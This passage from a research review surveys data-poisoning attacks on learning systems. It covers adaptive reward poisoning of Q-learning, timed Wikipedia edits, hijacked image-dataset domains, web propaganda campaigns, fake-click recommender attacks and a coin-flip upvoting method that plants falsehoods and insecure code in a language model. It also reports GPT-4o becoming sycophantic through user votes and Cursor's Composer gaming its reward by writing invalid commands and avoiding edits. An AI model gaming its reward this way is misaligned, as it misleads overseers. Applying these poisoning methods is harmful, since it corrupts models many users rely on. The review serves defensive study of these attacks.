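Here $r_t$ is the true reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The attacker's change $\delta_t$ is at most $\Delta$ in either direction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and in the experiments it acted at random 10% of the time. The attacker knows the environment and the learning rule, and wants the agent to prefer certain actions in a set of target states.

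Zhang and colleagues' main example is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the agent should always move right. The attacker wants it to move right everywhere except at the far left, where it should keep walking into the wall. This is difficult because the agent starts next to the goal. Once it has learned to move right, it goes left only by chance, about 5% of the time, and almost never reaches the wall. Each extra state makes the expected wait for it to get there about 19 times longer, according to their formula.

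A non-adaptive attacker here follows a fixed rule that always makes the same change for the same state, action and next state. In one such attack, the attacker works out false rewards that make the policy the attacker wants the best one, applies them, and waits for the agent to learn.

Their Fast Adaptive Attack reads the agent's table at every step. It starts with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point and sets rewards that lead the agent there by the shortest route. When the agent arrives, the attacker teaches it the desired action, then moves on to the next target state without undoing what the agent has already learned. In the row of states, the attacker first makes moving left attractive and teaches the agent to walk into the wall. It then works back towards the goal, teaching the agent to move right from each state. The order matters because an agent that had already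 learned to turn back before the wall would rarely reach it.

To make the agent prefer the action it has just taken, the attacker adds

$$\delta_t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigl[\max_{a \ne a_t} Q_t(s_t, a) - Q'_{t+1}(s_t, a_t) + \text{margin}\Bigr]_+$$

where $Q'_{t+1}$ is the value that the entry would have after an honest update, and the plus sign means that the attacker adds nothing if the result is negative. Suppose the best alternative has a value of 0.5, the honest update would give −0.1, and the margin is 0.1. With the experiments' learning rate of 0.9, the attacker adds about 0.78, and the action becomes the agent's favourite after one update. An attacker who can't see the table doesn't know how much to add.

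This speed depends on several conditions. Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of steps before the attack succeeds for good is, on average, at most

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-p} + \frac{|A|}{1-p}\left(\frac{|A|}{p}\right)^{k} D$$

for $k$ target states, $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, episodes of at most $H$ steps and a probability $p$ of acting at random. $D$ is the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With two actions and $p = 0.1$, every extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. The bound is therefore polynomial in the number of states only if $k$ grows no faster than its logarithm, and if $H$ and $D$ don't grow too fast either.

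The attacker must also be free to make large changes. In the five-state example, the guarantee for the adaptive attack required a limit $\Delta$ of 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal, while the guarantee for the fixed attack required only 0.132. When $\Delta$ was 1, the best adaptive attack imposed its policy in 13 steps, and fixed attacks were much slower. When $\Delta$ was 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones.

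Below some limit, no attacker can win, whatever they observe. If the learning rate falls at a suitable speed and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it will eventually learn the correct policy whenever

$$\Delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\bigl[Q^*(s, \text{best action}) - Q^*(s, \text{second-best action})\bigr]$$

where $Q^*$ contains the true values. In the example this limit is only 0.0069. A designer can raise it by choosing rewards that leave a wide gap between good and bad actions.

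### Whether fixed attacks have to be slow

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but their proof gives only an upper limit on the steps needed by one non-adaptive attack they constructed. That limit depends on how long the agent takes to try every action in every state, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. An upper limit can't show that an attack is slow, and they didn't prove a lower limit for all non-adaptive attacks.

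Their evidence for a real gap comes from experiments on rows of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with a limit of 2 on each change. The time taken by the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the time taken by the adaptive attacks grew linearly. However, they searched for fixed attacks with a reinforcement learning algorithm that didn't reliably find the best possible attack. In separate tests, the same algorithm never found a fully successful adaptive attack unless it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack. A better search might therefore find faster fixed attacks.

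The comparison also leaves out an attacker who changes tactics on a preset schedule. Such an attacker could reward moves to the left for a set number of steps and then switch to the final rewards, without looking at the agent's table. The fixed rule can't do this because it ignores time, so some of the adaptive attacker's advantage may come from working in stages rather than from seeing the table.

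Fixed attacks can work well in practice. In Xu and Singh (2023), *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. They simply subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's action and the one they want:

$$\delta_t = -\Delta \cdot \text{distance}\bigl(a_t,\ \text{target action in } s_t\bigr)$$

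The penalty depends only on the current state and action, so this attack is a fixed rule, although Xu and Singh call it an "adaptive target attack". With a limited budget, the attack made several modern deep learning agents act much as the attacker wanted in standard control tasks such as MountainCar and HalfCheetah. As in the bandit attacks, the attacker intervenes less as the agent learns to avoid the penalty.

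Xu and Singh measure success by the actions the agent takes during training, so states it never visits don't count. Zhang and colleagues instead require the right preference in every target state, including a far corner the agent has no reason to visit. A fixed rule struggles to meet that requirement, but it should do better when the agent explores efficiently, which Xu and Singh assume in their analysis.

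### Why the results are compatible

In Blanc and Valiant's setting, the learner has no influence on the clean data. If it asks for more examples, it gets more of the same kind, and it can discard most of them at random after the attacker has finished. A Q-learning agent can't rely on this, because its next state depends on its action, which depends on rewards that the attacker may already have changed. The attacker therefore influences which data the agent sees. If the agent never visits the left end of the row, it won't learn anything about that end by recording more steps and choosing some at random.

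A one-shot attacker can't observe the learner during training, because it acts before training starts. A sample-adaptive attacker sees which examples the learner will receive. An attacker in reinforcement learning sees what the agent has learned so far and can use that to decide what the agent will experience next.

The two papers also differ on what counts as a large advantage. Blanc and Valiant call two attackers equivalent even if the learner must raise its sample size to the fourth power to cancel the difference between them. A learner that can't even square its sample size still has good reason to hide its data from an attacker.

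Which theoretical setting a retrained system is closer to depends largely on whether the deployed model affects the data it will learn from next. A model that predicts the categories of news headlines probably has little effect on what journalists write, so it is closer to the setting of the equivalence theorem, at least within one retraining cycle. A news site that learns only from clicks on the articles it showed is closer to a bandit.

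Even when the data depend on the model, an attacker may gain little from watching it if they can predict how it will change, as they can with the centroid detector. Observation is more valuable when the learner makes random choices the attacker can't predict, or when the right change to the data depends on values that only the learner holds.

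## Poisoning web data that is collected again for each model

Anyone can publish poisoned data on the web, watch what language models do and then change the data. But a model can't learn from the change until its developer collects new data and trains on it, so developers' schedules limit how often an attacker can adapt.

### How often developers refresh their data

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Common Crawl released a new crawl for every month from June 2025 to August 2026. According to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), Common Crawl copied 2.14 billion pages between 7 and 20 August and published them on 24 August. About a third were at addresses it had never visited before.

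New models arrive less often. The table gives dates from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and from Anthropic's documentation pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. The data dates are the end of GPTBot's crawl for the OpenAI models and the training cut-off for the Claude models.

| Model | Data up to | Released | Shortest possible gap |
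|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | About 15 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 18 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | May 2026 | 3 September 2026 | About 14 weeks |

Some data is collected later than this. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as 6 August, four weeks before release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists crawling up to July 2026, the month the model came out. Neither company says how much data it collected this late or which stage of training used it, so an attacker can't count on the shorter gap between collection and release.

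A new model doesn't always use new data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same January 2026 cut-off for three models, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for four more. From August 2025, Anthropic's cut-offs moved forward about five months at a time. The latest data that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra dates from August 2025, February 2026 and August 2026, six months apart. Each company has been refreshing its data roughly twice a year.

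### Two rounds a year

An adaptive attacker would publish some pages, wait for a crawler to copy them and for the developer to train and release a model, question the model, and then revise the pages. The crawl might take a month, if the crawler visits the pages at all, and training and release might take another two to five months, so one round takes roughly three to six months. Since each developer refreshes its data only about twice a year, the attacker gets about two rounds a year with each.

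Unlucky timing can halve that, because an attacker who misses one model's data cut-off has to wait for the next refresh. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the data for Fable 5.1 ended the same month, so an attacker had at most three weeks to test the first model, rewrite the poison and get it crawled. After GPT-5.2 came out, an attacker had between seven and eleven weeks before the latest date that OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5's data.

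Adapting an attack between web crawls is much slower than adapting the attacks on online learners described earlier. At two rounds a year, the 500-round clustering test that Zhang and colleagues used would take 250 years. Because developers release models at different times, an attacker can learn from one company's model before another company's next crawl, but the two companies may filter their data differently.

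The attacker can get some feedback sooner. Common Crawl's archives are public and come with an index of addresses, so an attacker can check every month whether the crawl has copied a page. This doesn't show whether a developer's filters kept the page or whether a model learned from it. The attacker could test that between releases by training small models on public crawl data, as a one-shot attacker would.

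Slow refreshes hinder an attacker who never adapts less than one who does. GPTBot's data for GPT-6 Astra goes back to about March 2013, which suggests that OpenAI adds to an archive rather than training only on recent data. Poison that stays in such an archive could affect each new model, and Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor.

### Poison placed just before a snapshot

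An attacker can poison training data through Wikipedia even though its editors often remove vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a bad edit captured in a snapshot stays there after an editor reverts it on the live site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how often an attacker could make an edit just before the snapshot reached the article.

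At the time, the English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict when a snapshot would reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ is the start of the previous one, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ is the time the previous one reached the article. If the previous snapshot reached the article six hours after it started, the attacker expects the same delay again. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the start times. The attacker can estimate $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ by checking which edits to that article and its neighbours appear in the previous snapshot.

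Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes, and uncertainty about the earlier times added roughly another 30 minutes. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, so many edits would have survived long enough. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who chose the best moment could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

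The researchers calculated these figures from past edits, without altering Wikipedia. The figures don't account for blocked accounts or limits on editing speed, which would stop anyone from poisoning so many articles at once. But they allow only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again.

The attacker has to time the edit well but doesn't need to observe the model, which may not exist yet. The poison gets into the snapshot only if the snapshot reaches the article after the edit and before an editor removes it. An attacker who studies one snapshot to time the next edit better is adapting to the data collection, not to the learner, so the attack is online but not adaptive.

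A refresh can help the defender, because replacing an old snapshot with a newer one removes the poison unless the attacker has edited the article again.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to the snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a randomly timed edit, if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

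### Changed content behind published links

Large image datasets often consist of links and captions, because storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive or legally risky. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from their original websites. By then, some of the websites' domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses, which the dataset still pairs with the original captions.

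Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets. For no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older set of celebrity photos. Older datasets contained more expired domains, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for those domains to expire.

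To test the attack, the researchers trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced only images hosted on domains that an attacker could have bought. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen picture as the intended object in 60% of cases. The same number of replacements made an image generator's safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe in 90% of cases.

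The researchers also bought some expired domains, put no images on them, and recorded who tried to download from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The owner of a domain can therefore see when people are collecting the data and change the images between downloads. This makes repeated downloading risky, but a developer who keeps an early copy is safe from later changes. With Wikipedia, however, an old copy can preserve an attack.

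Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already tried this on LAION-400M and on CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. They found no attack. The closest match was a CC3M domain whose new owner was using it to show advertisements.

After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each image file. A changed file gives a different code, so a downloader can discard it. The researchers also added this check as an option in img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they saw. But websites often resize or recompress images for innocent reasons. Of CC3M's images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded most of the remaining images. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and three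 datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence language models by publishing on the web. This group of about 150 pro-Russian websites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025).

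The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the articles as part of the chatbots' training data, but NewsGuard's figure doesn't establish this, because a chatbot can also repeat an article it finds through a web search.

False web pages can reach chatbots quickly through search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too soon for a new model to have trained on the page, so the chatbots must have found it by searching, even though the post's title refers to training data.

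Later audits also suggest that hostile sources reach answers mainly through search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The Pravda network made up only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

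That result is evidence that the network doesn't dominate what chatbots find, at least on this topic. It doesn't show whether models learned anything from the network in training, because a model can repeat what it has learned without citing a source.

The choice of questions seems to matter a lot. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) summarises a study that put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In July 2026, the think tank Demos got a much higher figure for a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or strengthened the foundation's claims (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026). Demos also warned that chatbots' searches retrieve false material from credible-looking sites.

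Other reports from 2026, including Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) and The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), show that chatbots cite sanctioned Russian propaganda outlets or make them available to users. They do not show that the propaganda reached users through training.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions with web search turned off. If a model still repeats a claim, it probably learned it in training. If it repeats a claim only with search on, and the claim first appeared after the model's training data ended, search is the likely cause. Even then, the Pravda network is hard to test because it copies so much of its content. A model might have learned the same claim from the original article or from a fact-check that quoted it. The best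 evidence would be a model repeating an invented detail or unusual phrase that had appeared only on the network's sites.

### Feeding bad data to crawlers

Some campaigns openly try to damage models. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, aims to trick AI companies' crawlers into collecting data that makes their models worse. Futurism reports that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, citing a source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site.

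Website owners can help spread poisoned text. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated plugin for forum software, fetches the text, puts it on a forum's pages, and replaces it at least once a day.

By default, the plugin also adds the poisoned pages to the forum's robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit, so the poison mostly reaches crawlers that ignore the file. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers respect such instructions, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate". If they do, GPTBot and ClaudeBot will skip the poisoned pages unless the forum's owner changes the setting.

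An attacker would also need more than a few hundred pages to make a model worse in general, because Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage depends on the share of bad data. Poisoning even 0.1% of Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would have taken about 2.1 million pages, and developers also remove duplicates and low-quality text before training. There seems to be no public measurement of how much of Poison Fountain's text has survived these steps, or of any harm to a released model.

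### How to recognise an attacker who has adapted

A campaign can keep publishing new text without adapting to models. The Pravda network's articles change with the news, and Poison Fountain's text changes on a timer, so both could keep doing this even if their operators never checked a chatbot's answers.

To show that an attacker adapted to a model, investigators would need dated copies of the poison from before and after the model's release. The changes should follow from what the model did. For instance, the attacker might rewrite the claims that the model rejected and leave alone the ones it already repeated. Records of the attacker questioning the model, or messages about the results, would make the case much stronger. With search turned off, the next model trained on newer data should then repeat more of the rewritten claims, with no similar increase for the unchanged ones.

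No public evidence of this kind appears to exist for any campaign. An attacker may well have adapted to chatbots' search results, where feedback takes a day instead of half a year, but we could learn little about training from changes made for that reason.

Researchers could measure how much adapting helps an attacker without waiting to detect a real attack. They could publish harmless invented facts on their own websites, then rewrite half of them after each new model based on its answers and the other half without looking at the answers. With about two data refreshes a year, following three generations of models would take more than a year.

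## Attacks on systems that learn from their users

An attacker who poisons web pages may wait half a year to see the result in a language model, but the wait can be a few hours if a product learns from its own users. When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", or a programmer accepts a line of code that an AI assistant suggests, the response can become training data for the next version. An attacker can therefore query the system, supply some of its training data and query it again after the update.

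Attacking a system that learns from its users is the closest that most real attackers can get to being the adaptive attacker described in theory. But the attackers that Zhang and colleagues analysed could read the learner's parameters or its table of values before every action, while a user sees only what the product displays.

### What a user can observe

A recommender displays ranked lists, so an attacker with a few accounts can check whether an item has moved up. A spammer can send messages to their own accounts and see which ones reach the inbox. Chatbots are harder to read because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose an update raises the chance of a particular answer from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To notice this, the attacker has to ask the same question many times before and after the update. The change is about twice the random error when the number of attempts on each side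 is

$$n \approx \frac{4\,\bigl[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

A rise from 5% to 15% takes about 70 attempts before and 70 after. A rise from 5% to 6% takes about 4,200.

Even a clear change may have nothing to do with the attacker, because the update also includes other users' feedback and whatever else the developer changed. The attacker could better isolate their own effect by also tracking a similar answer they haven't tried to influence. They also need to know when an update happened. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it didn't proactively announce one ChatGPT update because it expected the effect to be subtle. When a developer tests a new version on a small group of users, two of the attacker's accounts may be talking to different models.

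Companies can deliberately make it harder for attackers to see how a system responds to them. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) drew on experience of fighting abuse at Google and advised developers to give as little feedback as possible, delay it, and limit how often anyone can test a system. In response, attackers buy fake or stolen accounts to get around the limits, and a black market now supplies them.

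### How often products update

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They write that most other developers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months.

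Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs tests to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it.

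OpenAI updated GPT-4o more slowly, with five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in roughly the year after its launch in May 2024.

The 500 rounds of Zhang and colleagues' clustering test, which would take 250 years with web crawls, would take much less time with some of these products:

| Model | Time between updates | Time for 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, to May 2025 | About 10 weeks | About 100 years |
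| Composer | 5 hours at the fastest | At least 104 days |
| Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 31 to 42 days |

However, the attacker in the clustering test could alter every example, while one Cursor user supplies a tiny part of each batch. Cursor also needs large batches to make progress because Composer's training signal is so noisy, and large batches favoured the defender in Margiotta and colleagues' analysis.

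How much feedback would an attacker need? Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of Tab's reward that allows a rough calculation. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for making it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should learn to make suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Now suppose honest users accept a bad suggestion with probability $q$, and an attacker supplies a share $v$ of the responses to it and always accepts. The overall acceptance rate is $v + (1-v)q$, which passes 25% when

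$$v > \frac{0.25 - q}{1 - q}$$

The attacker needs just over 6% of the responses if honest users accept the suggestion 20% of the time, and 21% if they accept it 5% of the time.

Either share would take a huge number of fake responses for a suggestion that thousands of programmers see every hour, but a few dozen might be enough for one that appears only with an obscure software library. How popular the target is may therefore matter more than the size of the product. But the calculation treats each suggestion separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, and Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. The attacker also can't accept a suggestion that the model never makes.

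### When feedback goes wrong without an attacker

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the world's most widely used models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. User feedback had helped to cause this behaviour, although nobody had attacked the model.

During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. It initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' votes can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the shift towards flattery. In its first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

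We can't tell from this how far the votes alone would have moved the model, because the same update changed other things, including how the model used memory and newer data. We can learn more from how the checks failed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Testing whether users like a model is a poor way to catch one that has learned to please them. An attacker might be just as hard to notice if their votes pushed the model in a direction that many honest users already favoured.

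Composer also exploited gaps in its training signal. Cursor originally threw away examples in which the model tried to use a software tool but wrote an invalid command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits.

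### Attempts on deployed systems

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case of users corrupting an AI system, but it may not have involved poisoning. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016, and the bot soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. The company's first statement, which Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*, suggested that learning was the cause: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Microsoft later blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", according to Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)*.

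Tay's vulnerability could have been much simpler than a flaw in training. When a user told it to "repeat after me", it did, which a bot can do without learning anything. One press report in the AI Incident Database, based on a search through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

Some of Tay's strange tweets were unprompted, though. Another article in the AI Incident Database cites them as evidence that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. In its example, Tay was asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and described Hitler as "the inventor of atheism" in its answer. This is weak evidence, because Tay could have picked up a link between Hitler and atheism from text it learned from before launch. Better evidence would be a distinctive phrase that Tay began using with other people only after the trolls had supplied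 it, but no such evidence seems to be public.

The trolls adapted in the sense that they tried things and shared what worked. But once they found the "repeat after me" trick, they could have used it on a bot that never trained again.

Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary that Gmail's spam filter learns. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Unlike the attack on SpamBayes, which made ordinary mail look like spam, these attempts aimed to make spam look like ordinary mail, which requires control of accounts that receive spam.

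Bursztein doesn't say how far any of the attempts moved the filter, or whether the spammers changed their approach after seeing the results. If one group made several of the attempts, it was an online attacker, but we can't tell from the account whether it was adaptive.

Attackers also misuse feedback by reporting a competitor's legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein found a black-market post discussing how to use Google to remove a competitor and advised companies never to let user reports lead directly to penalties.

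More recent incidents called "poisoning" work differently. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, describes how organisations planted biased instructions in the memory that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot keep between conversations. These instructions change what the model reads without changing its parameters, and can influence later recommendations, for example about health or finance.

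*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways of feeding false information to AI companies' crawlers. Such misinformation groups once caused DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Their posts look like first-person accounts, and a search tool can pick them up immediately. There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which attackers changed a deployed language model's parameters through its feedback buttons.

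### Learning by trial against a hidden recommender

Anyone with an account on a shopping or video site can fake the clicks that its recommender learns from. In *PoisonRec*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) built an attacker that learns which clicks to fake without knowing how the recommender works.

The attacker uses reinforcement learning. It chooses a sequence of items for a fake user to click on, adds these clicks to the recommender's data and receives a reward that depends on the resulting recommendations. It then adjusts its strategy to make successful sequences more likely and tries again. Because a site may offer a very large number of items, the attacker chooses each one by moving down a binary tree. With a million items, this takes about 20 choices between two branches instead of one choice among a million.

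Song and colleagues tested the attacker on eight widely used recommendation algorithms and four real datasets, and report that it performed well on various systems. The attacker is fully adaptive because it uses what it observes after one batch of poisoned data to choose the next.

A hidden recommender doesn't announce how well an attack has worked, so the attacker needs a way to measure it. *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) uses "spy users", accounts that the attacker can check after each injection. For a fake profile of $T$ clicks, the reward is

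$$r_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|\hat U|} \displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat U|} \mathrm{HR}(\hat u_i, v^*, k) & \text{after the last click} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{after every earlier click} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat U$ is the set of spy users, and $\mathrm{HR}$ is 1 if the target item $v^*$ appears among the top $k$ recommendations for spy user $\hat u_i$ and 0 otherwise. If the item appears on 3 of 50 spy users' lists, the reward is 0.06. The attacker gets only this one number for the whole profile, so it needs many attempts to work out which clicks helped.

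The 2024 review *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that attacks based on reinforcement learning use data inefficiently and that their training can be unstable. On a real site, each attempt would also require more fake accounts and a wait for the recommender to retrain. Fake clicks from earlier attempts would still be in the data, making it harder to measure the effect of the latest ones.

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) avoids much of this work by training the attacker on a simulated recommender and estimating the influence of each fake click mathematically instead of through repeated training. In experiments, the attack promoted its target items more effectively than every method the researchers compared it with. If an attacker develops a plan this way and then carries it out on the real site without checking the results, the plan is adapted to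 the simulator but stays fixed during the real attack.

### Changing a language model by voting

A chatbot's users can't write its training examples directly, because they only choose the prompt and rate the answer the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way around this. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer on heads or a false one on tails. When the false answer appears, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. The attacker can also give the true answer a thumbs-down when that appears.

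The coin flip makes the votes count for more. Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. At the start of training, the average effect of one attempt is roughly proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

The first factor is included because the attacker can reward the false answer only when the model produces it. The second is included because the vote teaches the model little if it already prefers that answer. The product is largest when $p$ is one half and about 25 times smaller when $p$ is 1%.

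Models follow such instructions often enough for the attack to work. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%, and Zephyr-7B, the model used in the main experiments, in 68%.

Hillel and colleagues first tried to teach Zephyr that a fictional animal called a wag exists. They trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them poisoned, using KTO, a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. They then removed the coin-flip instruction and asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about wags. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards. The figure after training was 65% when the attacker had also ended the coin-flip prompt with the question "What is a wag?"

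The attack also worked with false financial news. The model preferred the false headlines 34% of the time before training and 80.7% afterwards. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was still 73%. As with Souly and colleagues' backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most clean feedback is about other subjects and so doesn't counteract the poison. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

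These figures come from two-choice questions. Getting the model to state the falsehoods in its own words was much harder. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, it went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the dataset, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Insecure code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues rewarded programs that switch off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code with this flaw in 60% of open-ended tests. They suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to overturn a fact. The training method may also matter. With DPO, they report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though they call the results comparable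 to those with KTO.

Because all users share the updated model, one person's votes could change the answers that everyone gets. Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and trained the model only once. Their attack was one-shot by the definitions used here. Although the attacker had to see each answer before voting on it, the voting rule was fixed in advance, and the attacker never queried the updated model to decide what to do next.

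Repeating the attack over several rounds might make it stronger. When Hillel and colleagues placed false answers to ordinary questions directly in the training data, which a user can't do, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time. If the model gave false answers 16% of the time after an update, a returning attacker could find some in reply to ordinary questions and upvote them without the coin flip. Each round could make such answers more common, giving the attacker more to upvote. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this, and honest users would be voting on the same answers in the meantime.

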